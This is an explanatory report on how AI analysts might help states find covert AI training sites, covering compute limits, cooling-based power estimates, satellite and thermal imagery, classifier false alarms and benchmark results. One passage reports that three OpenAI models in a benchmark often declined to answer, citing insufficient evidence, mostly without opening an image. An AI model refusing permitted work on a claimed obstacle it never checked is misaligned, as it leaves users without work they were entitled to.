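# Using advanced AI for intelligence collection against covert AI training projects

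## The covert project, the collector and the claim to be tested

Intelligence collection against covert AI training is the effort of one or more states to find computing sites where another party is secretly building advanced AI in breach of an agreed limit. A *covert project* is an AI training effort above that limit that its operator hides from the parties enforcing it. States have not yet concluded a treaty that caps AI training, but researchers have drafted several since 2024, and most of the drafts depend at some point on somebody finding undeclared sites. Governments would need much the same search if they backed a single sanctioned project and wanted to know whether anyone was secretly catching up with it. The newer idea is that a highly capable AI system could do much of the searching, because it could read far more satellite images, electricity data, customs records and intercepted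 messages than any human staff could.

Suppose a state signs an agreement capping the size of training runs, declares most of its data centres, and keeps 100,000 H100-equivalents running at an undeclared site. The H100 is an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, and analysts count other chips by the number of H100s that would do the same amount of computing. A state that wanted 100,000 undeclared chips could plausibly get them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites another estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips for 2024 and 2025 alone. Neither figure implies that the chips are all at one secret site, and evading an exporter's licensing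 rules is easier than evading every foreign intelligence service for years.

### What the project needs

Developers produce an AI model by training it. Chips run huge quantities of text and other data through the model, and after each batch the software adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to improve its outputs. A large training run uses thousands of closely linked chips for weeks or months, so it is a physical undertaking as well as a software one.

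*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts. The secret site has ten times as many chips, so it needs about 100 megawatts day and night, roughly the average consumption of 80,000 American homes. Nearly all of that power ends up as heat, which the operator must remove through chillers, cooling towers or a nearby body of water. The building can be modest. Koopmanschap and Barten put a 10,000-chip facility at some 2,000 square metres, so the secret site would cover about three football pitches.

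The project's cost is harder to reduce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. At that rate, 100,000 H100s cost a little over $3 billion, excluding construction and electrical equipment. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of more than 500 machines, also puts the hardware cost of the largest systems in the billions of dollars. The project also needs researchers who have run training at this scale before, technicians to replace failed parts, construction crews and guards.

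Each of these needs leaves a trace. Chips appear in a manufacturer's sales records and in shipping documents, power requires a grid connection or fuel deliveries, and cooling equipment stands on a roof or beside a wall. Payments pass through banks, and researchers who join a secret programme tend to stop publishing. Few of these traces point to AI on their own, since a steelworks can draw as much electricity and a hospital also has chillers. Analysts reserve the word *signature* for a trace that separates one kind of facility from others, and much of the difficulty is that most traces are not signatures. The operator will also try to hide or disguise the traces. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists a way to suppress each trace it identifies, such as using shell companies to hide payments or building inside a power plant to hide electricity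 use.

### What the limit is

A *compute threshold* is the amount of computing power above which a rule applies. Most drafts express it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications in a training run. A threshold can also be set in operations per second, a measure of speed, in which case it limits the machine rather than the run.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them, and only four set numerical limits on training compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set the strictest limit, prohibiting any run above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval and monitoring above 10²². Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) would prohibit runs above 10²⁵. Miotti and colleagues (2025) and Anthony Aguirre (2025) both set the prohibition at 10²⁷ and would license runs from 10²⁵ upwards. The strictest limit would have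 prohibited the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations by the figures Scher, Abecassis and colleagues use. The first model above 10²⁶ in Epoch AI's records was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, based on extrapolation.

The strictest and loosest limits differ by a factor of a thousand, which changes what a collector has to look for. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. The length of a run in seconds is therefore the total number of operations divided by the product of the number of chips and 4 × 10¹⁴.

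| Size of run (operations) | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 7 hours | 3 days | 4 weeks |
| 10²⁵ | 3 days | 4 weeks | 10 months |
| 10²⁶ | 4 weeks | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10²⁷ | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |

The secret site needs most of a year to exceed a limit of 10²⁷, and smaller sites hardly matter unless many work together. With a limit of 10²⁴, the secret site exceeds it within its first day, and a site one hundredth the size does so in a month. The stricter limit leaves a wider margin of safety but makes the collector's task much harder, since Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable only for sites of at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

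Nobody is likely to catch a seven-hour computation while it is running, so drafters make possessing the hardware an offence too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Miotti and colleagues cap speed at 10¹⁹ operations a second, and Aguirre at 10²⁰. The peak speed of 100,000 H100s is about 10²⁰, ten times the first cap and about equal to the second. Under such rules, the collector has to find the machine but doesn't have to establish what it computed.

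### Who proposes to look, and how

The early list, by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), has ten methods, five of which require little or no access to the suspected country: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed far more methods and assumed a tougher opponent, a well-resourced state trying to subvert the regime. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), and a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues on six layers of verification both include satellites, aircraft and human sources. In the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, intelligence agencies and domestic police forces together locate the existing chips. The latest of these plans is *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario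 by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the scenario, the AI Futures Project expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips.

Researchers differ in how much they trust detection. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than rely on finding secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at distributed training, which links separate sites over a network. Several clusters of, say, 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, and each would look unremarkable. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include satellite surveillance and only two include intercepting communications or other cyber intelligence. The proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre contain no measures for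 finding hidden sites, although both include a prohibition that a hidden site could break.

### Collection, analysis and inspection

Collection is the gathering of raw material, such as satellite pictures, copied messages and customs forms. Analysis turns that material into a finding, for instance that a certain warehouse holds computers. In an inspection, people enter the site and look, which requires the consent of the state that controls it, given either on the day or in advance by treaty.

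The collector is usually a national intelligence service. It uses what arms control negotiators call *national technical means*, such as satellites, interception and other collection that a state runs without the target's consent. Wasil and colleagues stretch the term to cover whistleblowers and bank reports, because they include any method that works without the suspected state's approval. Some data can be collected with or without that approval. For example, a foreign service can steal electricity data from a grid operator, or a treaty can require the operator to accept measuring devices. Both methods may yield the same data, but the host state knows about the devices and can tamper with them, whereas it may never learn of the theft.

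In nuclear verification the two approaches already work together. The International Atomic Energy Agency, as Wasil and colleagues note, uses satellite images to check what states have told it and to plan inspections. That is mostly *confirmation*, which means checking a site that somebody already suspects. *Discovery* means finding a site that nobody had suspected, and it is harder because the search begins with an entire country. A method that works well for confirmation may therefore work badly for discovery. If it wrongly flags one innocent building in a thousand, the error rate hardly matters when checking a single building, but a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads.

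### The claim

An *AI analyst* is an AI system that searches, translates, compares and interprets intelligence data and reports its conclusions. The hope that such a system could police an agreement largely by itself rests on four premises:

1. A covert project large enough to be dangerous leaves traces.
2. Somebody collects those traces.
3. A superior AI analyst turns them into findings that human analysts would miss or would reach too late.
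4. The findings are good enough to act on with few inspections or none.

The first premise is fairly safe for a site of 100,000 chips but less so for smaller projects. Koopmanschap and Barten expect dangerous projects to shrink, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computing. The second depends on budgets, orbits, agents and luck, and the public knows little about any of them. AI progress affects the third most directly. Wasil and colleagues suggested in 2024 that image-classification methods from nuclear non-proliferation work could identify data centres, and today's systems can do much more than classify images.

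The fourth premise goes well beyond what the drafters propose. Six of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison provide for *challenge inspections*, which let a treaty party demand a visit to a suspected undeclared site at short notice. A mistake could also have serious consequences, since the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues provides for sanctions and, if necessary, the disruption of a forbidden project. A finding that justifies another satellite pass may be far too weak to justify sanctions or disruption.

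Whether a better analyst helps depends on why a question has gone unanswered. A question is *analysis-limited* if collectors have gathered the data but nobody has worked out what they show. Suppose a commercial satellite photographed a 2,000-square-metre building with far more cooling towers than a building that size should need, and the picture has sat in an archive for two years because no analyst had a reason to open it. An AI system that searches the whole archive could find it tomorrow. A question is *collection-limited* if nobody ever gathered the data. Suppose a foreign service wants to know how much power a hidden site used last March, and the site runs on its own generators. If nobody outside the site ever obtained a meter reading, fuel record or thermal image, even the best analyst can only guess.

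The same site can fall under either heading, depending on which archive the analyst has. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI, which maps American data centres from public sources, as saying that some sites are so obscure that no news report, rumour or database mentions them. An analyst who works from documents cannot find such a site. But satellites have photographed the land it stands on, so an analyst who can search all the images may find it just by looking.

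The four premises form a chain, so the chance that a covert project leads to a finding good enough to act on is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Take invented values of 0.95 for traces, 0.6 for collection, 0.5 for analysis and 0.7 for sufficiency. The product is about 0.2. Perfect analysis would raise the third value to 1 and double the product to about 0.4, but the project would still escape more often than not. With these numbers, collection would then be the step most likely to fail.

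The links are not quite independent, which helps the AI analyst. A system that notices a suspicious building can help the collector decide where to point the next satellite or whose shipments to examine, which improves the second value as well as the third. Better evidence may also raise the fourth. But new collection can only record what happens after it begins. It can show how much heat the site gives off next month, but if the forbidden run finished in March, the site may be empty by then.

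## What a large training site looks like from above

Heat is among the hardest traces for a covert project to suppress. Electrical resistance in the chips turns nearly all of a computer's electricity into heat, whereas an aluminium smelter stores some of its energy in the metal it separates from ore. Only a tiny remainder leaves the building in another form, chiefly as light in fibre-optic cables. Better algorithms may reduce the electricity a project needs, but they don't change the share that becomes heat.

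Removing that heat from the building takes bulky machinery. Air or liquid carries it from the chips to a loop of circulating coolant, which carries it to equipment outdoors. An air-cooled chiller is a refrigeration unit, usually a long box with many small fans on top. A cooling tower evaporates part of the water and has a few much larger fans. A dry cooler blows air over coils without evaporating water. Some chillers are indoors and pass their heat to cooling towers outside. The outdoor equipment needs a lot of moving air, so builders put it on the roof or around the walls, where a satellite can photograph it.

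Cooling towers are more revealing beside a small building than a large one. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that large towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and that only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a tower, compared with 43% of larger buildings. A row of them next to a 2,000-square-metre hall with 10,000 chips is therefore odd. A secret site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would cover some 20,000 square metres, which puts it among the larger buildings, so a tower alone would mean little there. However, 100 megawatts' worth of towers would still stand out.

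Amazon's standard data centres are an exception. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, they have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. An analyst therefore can't easily count their cooling equipment from overhead. Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as operators pack more power into each hall, but an operator who cared more about concealment than cost might keep it anyway.

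### From fans to chips

To recognise a large training site, analysts look for rectangular cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators along the building, and an electrical substation nearby. Warehouses and factories may have one of these features but seldom have all of them. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media that the team counts the cooling equipment to estimate a site's power, from which it can work out computing capacity and cost.

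Next, the analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and the fans on each, and measure the fans' diameter and the floor area of each unit. A statistical model, which the team fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, turns those measurements into a capacity in megawatts. Two formulas then give the site's power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

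Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole facility's power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. By the rule of thumb in SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2*, cooling uses 60 to 80% of the electricity that doesn't go to computing.

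The last step divides IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the processors, memory and networking around it:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis that xAI began in March 2025, allows a check on the whole procedure. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted 119 air-cooled chillers in an image from 22 August 2025. They estimated the cooling capacity at roughly 200 megawatts, enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, or 1.8 kilowatts a chip. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page describes an image from 8 September that showed 121 chillers, also enough for 200 megawatts, or 1.65 megawatts each. Epoch AI's method adds 14% for computing equipment outside the AI servers, which raises the power needed to about 2.1 kilowatts a chip. Assuming the 200 megawatts is all IT power, the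 site could run some 95,000 chips, or roughly 240,000 H100-equivalents at about 2.5 H100s a chip.

The company later disclosed in a stock-market filing that the site had about 110,000 GB200s and 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI takes the power figure to cover only the AI servers, adds the 14%, and arrives at 239 megawatts and 278,000 H100-equivalents. The calculation from chillers was thus about 14% too low, and Ontiveros and colleagues got the number of chips right months before the filing. But both teams knew whose site it was, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had been posting about the hardware.

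Errors can be larger than that, because manufacturers' specifications imply that the true cooling capacity may be double or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In practice, Epoch AI's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of reference values, and it thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 megawatts, the true figure is probably between 70 and 140. Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference values, so the model may be less accurate for unfamiliar equipment.

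Mistaking one type of cooling for another causes worse errors. When the team applied its cooling-tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building that size. The machines turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The image was good enough, so the mistake was in the analysis, and an AI analyst with a fuller catalogue of cooling equipment might have avoided it.

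Even a correct count of cooling equipment can overstate how much power a site uses. At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, the team counted seven towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit implies. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page lists each building at only 79 megawatts of IT power, little more than a third of that. Cooling equipment sets an upper limit on a site's load, and the actual load may be well below it. The large sites in Epoch AI's database typically draw an average of only 60 to 80% of even their estimated capacity.

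Estimating a site's computing power from its megawatts also requires knowing the chip generation, which can't be seen in any image of a finished building. The three buildings in Omaha that Epoch AI lists as operational have the same IT power, but it estimates that the oldest holds 40,000 H100-equivalents and the newest 111,000. Epoch AI infers the chips from who owns the site and what that owner was buying at the time, but for a covert site the collector is still trying to find out both. By Epoch AI's figures for the two Colossus sites, 100,000 H100-equivalents need about 139 megawatts if the chips are H100s but only 86 if they are GB200s, so the round figure of 100 megawatts for the secret site is towards the lower end of that range.

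### Optical, thermal and radar sensors

Most of this counting relies on optical satellites, which record reflected sunlight and so are no use at night or through cloud. According to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 study by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, analysts can identify the main features of a large data centre at 50 centimetres per pixel. Epoch AI prefers 30 centimetres or less for counting fans. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites supply free and frequent images at 10 metres, which is enough to notice cleared land or a new roof but not a chiller. Sharp images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and the free archives have long gaps. The sharp images of the Emirati site in the Federation's study skip from mid-November 2024 to early April 2025.

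Thermal infrared sensors record the radiation that warm surfaces give off, so they also work in the dark. *HeatMat* (2026), a study of urban heat, notes that America's Landsat satellites measure surface temperature every 16 days at 100 metres per pixel. Each pixel covers a hectare. The secret site would fill about two pixels, and a 10,000-chip hall would fill a fifth of one, so the hall's heat would be averaged with that of the surrounding roofs and roads. If the site started up between two passes, an analyst might see a pixel or two grow slightly warmer, but a new asphalt car park could have the same effect. A lasting change over a campus of many hectares would be better evidence.

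The British company SatVu sells thermal images at 3.5 metres per pixel, sharp enough for an analyst to tell a row of chillers from the roof beside it. More than 800 of these pixels fit into one Landsat pixel, and the secret site would cover about 1,600 of them. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) describes using such images to find which cooling units and substations are under load, and to date a site's start from when its coolers warm up. The company's latest satellite, HotSat-2, went into orbit in March 2026, and its *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that the satellite photographed activity at a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced the first products. The vendor chose this example, and parts of a refinery are much hotter than a chiller.

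Thick cloud blocks the infrared radiation that thermal satellites detect, although SatVu advertises monitoring "regardless of weather". Thermal images also measure temperature rather than power. Most of a site's heat leaves as warm air or water vapour, which affects the image far less than a hot surface does, so the images are better for telling running units from idle ones than for measuring capacity. Each SatVu scene covers only 16 square kilometres, so somebody has to choose where to point the satellite, and frequent visits require several satellites. The NATO Innovation Fund (2026), an investor in SatVu, describes two planned for orbit in 2026 and three more under contract. A competitor, Hydrosat (2026), has announced a constellation that would return daily. Until such constellations are operating, many questions about when a site ran will remain hard to answer for lack of images.

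Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Commercial operators sell radar images with detail finer than a metre, and how often a satellite passes over a site depends on the size of the operator's fleet. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) describes analysts using optical and radar images to follow construction and estimate production rates at shipyards. The same approach would reveal a data centre being built under cloud. But radar doesn't measure temperature, so a finished hall looks much the same whether its chips are running or not.

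### Dating the start

The OpenAI campus in Abilene, Texas, shows how much doubt remains when analysts rely mostly on daylight photographs. Based on chillers, parked cars, a building permit and a company announcement, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* page says the first building became fully operational in late September 2025 and the second on 24 December. SynMax, which sells infrastructure monitoring, gives 31 July for both in its *Vulcan Weekly Research*, citing another data provider. Part of the five-month gap for the second building may come from different definitions, since a hall can start up long before all its chips are working.

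SynMax also flew drones with thermal cameras over the campus and found the heat exchangers on both buildings warm. This is good evidence that the equipment was running when the drones flew, though it doesn't establish the July date. The firm goes too far in calling it "definitive evidence of live AI workloads", because the exchangers would be warm whatever the computers were calculating. A foreign intelligence service could not count on flying drones over a covert site.

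For the later buildings, Epoch AI relied even more on company disclosures. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on 24 March 2026, but few cars were parked outside, and an Oracle post in April implied that they were not yet running. The team settled on late May as their start date. It listed Buildings 5 and 6 as operational after an Oracle executive mentioned them on an earnings call. An analyst watching a covert site would have only the chillers and cars to go on. Stoppages are harder still to detect. The campus went offline for days at a time in its first winter, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, and a daylight photograph from those days would have shown the same equipment in the same places.

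### Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' study compared images with official statements at two sites. In October 2024 Khazna, an Emirati data centre company, announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt facility in Ajman. A Sentinel-2 image from the previous day is consistent with this, showing a marked perimeter and disturbed earth. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken on 3 April shows bare ground where part of the foundation should be, and the steel was only nearing completion on 22 August. The company had first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, but builders were still finishing the roof in November.

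The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", and the company had already moved completion of the first phase to December 2026 by the time of the April statement. The images still provided an independent check on construction progress. An earlier image, taken in May 2024 before any announcement, showed two fenced construction yards and some storage units, but nothing that pointed to a data centre.

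xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, its first Memphis site, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12, within a new limit of 15. The decisive photographs came from an aircraft, although the Federation of American Scientists argues that a satellite could have worked as well. Estimates of the site's capacity based on its cooling equipment were less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

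Analysts have also used images to catch exaggerated claims. In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, but Epoch AI could find only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. In all of these cases, analysts were checking a public statement about a site, and they already knew where it was and what kind of building to expect. A covert operator would say nothing about the site or would declare it to be something else.

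### A data centre, AI chips or a forbidden run

Imagery is most reliable for telling whether a building is a data centre, because the distinguishing equipment is outdoors. Cooling equipment, generators and a substation are hard to explain together in any other way, and a series of dated images can also show the order in which they appeared. Some industrial sites have similar features. Scher and colleagues note that aluminium smelters need comparable power and have similar transmission lines, and they suggest sending inspectors to check that none has been converted into a secret data centre. But an analyst with a sharp, recent image of a large site will usually identify it correctly, and an AI analyst could make the same judgement for thousands of candidate sites.

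Establishing that the building holds AI chips is much harder. A conventional cloud data centre also has chillers, generators and a substation. Unusually heavy cooling for the floor area suggests AI, since AI servers use more power per square metre, but Bitcoin mines also use a lot of power. The thermal image SatVu uses to showcase its data-centre monitoring shows a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an optical image taken before the roof goes on may show the planned rack layout. There is no such opportunity when an operator moves into an existing building, as xAI did at both Memphis sites, a former Electrolux factory and a warehouse.

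Analysts can learn almost nothing from overhead images about whether those chips are training a prohibited model, because that depends on the software they are running. The same chips can train a new model or answer users' questions with an old one, and they give off heat either way. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to take over all of Colossus 1's computing capacity, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* page records no major change in the images between February and mid-June, apart from some solar panels.

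An analyst can still use images to estimate the most computation a site could have done. The chiller count at Colossus 2 implied 240,000 H100-equivalents. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, these could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. If thermal images showed the coolers warm throughout a fortnight, the analyst could conclude that the site had enough chips and time to cross that limit. Its operator could reply that the chips had been serving an approved model, and further analysis of the same images could not refute this.

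The evidence a collector needs depends on the rule being enforced. If a treaty caps the size of training runs, the collector needs evidence from inside the computers or from the people who run them. If the treaty bans possessing unmonitored chips, evidence that the building holds such chips is enough.

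## Searching a whole country's imagery for an unknown site

China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, and the secret site, at 20,000 square metres, would occupy roughly one part in 480 million of that. The analysts who studied Abilene, Ajman, Omaha and Memphis started with an address, so their successes are weak evidence of how well a search of a whole country would work.

### Where today's lists of sites come from

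Epoch AI's public catalogue is probably the closest thing to a worldwide search that outsiders can examine. In late November 2026 it listed 96 AI data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. That is an average of 157 megawatts, so the secret site would be smaller than a typical entry. The catalogue covered about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025, according to 404 Media, and Koopmanschap and Barten still used that figure in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% for September 2026, and Epoch AI's latest estimate, for 3 December, is 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

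For most entries, the team starts with written sources and then turns to satellite images. The sources are company announcements, news reports, commercial databases, social media posts and the team's own earlier list of computing clusters, which already included Abilene. For example, the team learned of Amazon sites in Mississippi from the New York Times. The researchers knew that some were in Madison County, so they scanned images of it, noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. This comes close to discovering an unknown site from imagery, but Madison County covers about 1,900 square kilometres and China is some 5,000 times larger. When scanning images fails, the team uses AI tools to look for a permit or other document with a more precise address.

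The team has also found sites that no document had pointed to. While looking for part of a Meta data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, it came across Amazon and Microsoft sites it hadn't known about. Data centres tend to cluster near power lines and fibre-optic cables, so a collector can search the most likely places first, though a covert operator can also work out which places those are.

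Other researchers work in much the same order. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) describes a list that began with vendors' records. The researchers converted each address to map coordinates, then checked an aerial or satellite image for a plausible building. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes a nuclear monitoring experiment in which analysts already knew the location of a dormant North Korean reactor and used thermal images to establish that it was probably running again.

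Epoch AI's catalogue is missing half of the world's AI chips, but few of their owners are likely to be hiding them. Epoch AI leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, gives priority to large ones, and often has no permit records for sites outside the United States. Its coverage figure shows how much a search that depends on public documents still misses, but not what a determined intelligence service could find. A covert project would produce far fewer public documents.

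The Federation of American Scientists doubts that optical imagery is suited to finding unknown data centres, because outsiders struggle to get sharp, recent images, a finished data centre changes little from month to month, and many of the buildings are too generic to recognise. An intelligence service with its own satellites avoids the first problem but not the other two. The Federation also describes automated detection as "primarily conceptual at present".

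### Clymer's classifier

Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident in satellite detection above about 10 megawatts, largely because of a data centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025. The classifier, a program that distinguishes data centres from other buildings, found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that level. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

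Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many large sites were in the sample, and a perfect score means little without that number. If there were 10, a classifier that misses a quarter of all large sites would still have a 6% chance of finding all 10. If there were 20, a classifier that misses one in eight would have a 7% chance of finding them all. The failures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a classifier that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

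The 10-megawatt boundary is imprecise too. The classifier missed every site below it, but the largest of those drew only 3.2 megawatts, so detection could start to fail anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The boundary has some independent support, because large cooling towers become economical at about the same size.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis. They think it shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts but doesn't establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Researchers can only test a classifier on known sites, so if the hardest sites to recognise are also the least likely to be known, the test will overstate how well the classifier works. The result also doesn't apply to an operator who puts the chillers under a false roof.

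### Base rates

Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate for the classifier either, and a search of a whole country depends on it more than on anything else. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings big enough to be candidates, and two of them are hidden training sites. A classifier with 95% sensitivity, meaning that it detects 95% of hidden sites, will flag 1.9 of the two on average. If it also wrongly flags 1% of innocent buildings, it produces about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that a flagged building is a hidden site is then 1.9 in about 1,002, or 0.19%. In general:

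Chance that a flagged building is a hidden site = (sensitivity × hidden sites) ÷ (sensitivity × hidden sites + false-alarm rate × innocent buildings)

The table applies the formula to other invented values, always with two hidden sites and 95% sensitivity.

| Candidate buildings | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Chance that a flagged building is a hidden site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 0.19% |
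| 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 1.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 16% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 3.7% |
| 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 | 79% |

Perfect sensitivity would raise the first result only from 0.19% to 0.20%. Cutting false alarms would help far more, but a low false-alarm rate is hard to prove. To be 95% confident that a classifier wrongly flags fewer than one building in 10,000, a tester would have to run it on about 30,000 buildings known not to be covert sites without a false alarm.

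Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Pilz and Heim thought this was probably an undercount. The 1% classifier would therefore produce roughly as many false alarms in one country as there were large data centres on Earth. If the threshold is lowered to 0.1 megawatts, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000, so a stricter treaty also means more innocent sites that could be mistaken for hidden ones.

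Even a perfect data centre classifier would flag every lawful data centre in the country. The collector can cross off those that the state has declared and focus on the undeclared ones, but this would miss a covert project hidden inside a declared cloud data centre.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the collector does next. If a sharp image costs a few thousand dollars, checking 1,000 flagged buildings costs a few million, which an intelligence service can afford. Demanding 1,000 inspections at short notice would be much harder. The follow-up also has to provide new information, because a cold-storage warehouse that resembles a data centre in one image will probably resemble one in the next. Other evidence, such as electricity or shipping records, can do more to tell them apart.

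### What AI models can do with satellite images

Several 2026 studies tested parts of this task. Mondal, Batra and Mall (2026), in *Aperture*, had a general-purpose AI model identify industrial facilities, such as steelworks and power plants, from their parts. They used 800 images from the United States, India and China, each covering about four square kilometres in enough detail to show a chimney. AI models usually shrink large images before processing them, which can reduce a gas storage tank to two or three pixels. Mondal and colleagues' program therefore zooms in by dividing the image into quarters, continuing with the most promising one, and repeating this until the part it is looking for would appear at a recognisable size.

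Their method beat the best comparable ones by more than 10 percentage points on a score that penalises both missed facilities and wrong labels. The shortcut also matters for a national search. Examining every crop at every level would take 341 views per image, and covering China would take about 2.4 million images of this size, so the model would need more than 800 million views for each part it looks for. However, a wrong choice early in the shortcut can send the search into the wrong quarter of the image.

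Mondal and colleagues also found that a model's stated confidence can be nearly useless. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, gave at least 90% confidence in 98.7% of 35,200 answers, and its average confidence was almost the same whether it answered that the part was present or absent. Such scores wouldn't help a collector decide which of 1,000 flagged buildings to check first. They got better results from the probabilities that the model assigned to "yes" and "no" before answering. But they asked the model only to choose among six kinds of facility, so the test doesn't show how often it would report a facility where there is none.

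A search also requires a model to notice objects that nobody has pointed out. *RICapBench* (Wang, Xu and Tan, 2026) tested 15 models on locating objects in overhead images and describing each one's appearance and surroundings, without any hint of what to look for. The highest score was 31.68 out of 100, and difficulty locating the objects was a major reason it was so low. The score combines both tasks, so it isn't the share of objects found. More than half of the objects in the dataset were small, as a chiller would be, so a model that can explain what a chiller is may still fail to spot one in an image.

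### Comparing years of images

The best evidence on change over time comes from *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It tested 12 AI models on 238 questions about how the land had changed in 56 places, most of them 10 to 30 kilometres across. The models were given satellite archives going back as far as 1984, and wrote their own code to remove clouds and reconcile data from different satellites. *EarthRecord* counted a question as solved only if the model got it right in all three attempts. Of the 226 questions that the archive could settle, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.4%, and three other models solved more than 80%.

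The six best models solved 92% of the questions they could answer by calculating directly from the measurements, such as a trend in vegetation, but only 61% of those that required mapping a change from the images. Finding new buildings on cleared land is closer to the mapping questions. Some of the failures occurred because three OpenAI models often declined to answer, citing insufficient evidence, mostly without opening an image. When they did answer the same type of question, they were right at least 85% of the time. Better instructions or training could plausibly fix that.

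For famous places, the models scored 55.9% from memory and 50% with the archive. Nobody has written about a covert site, so the models' memory would not help there and might mislead them.

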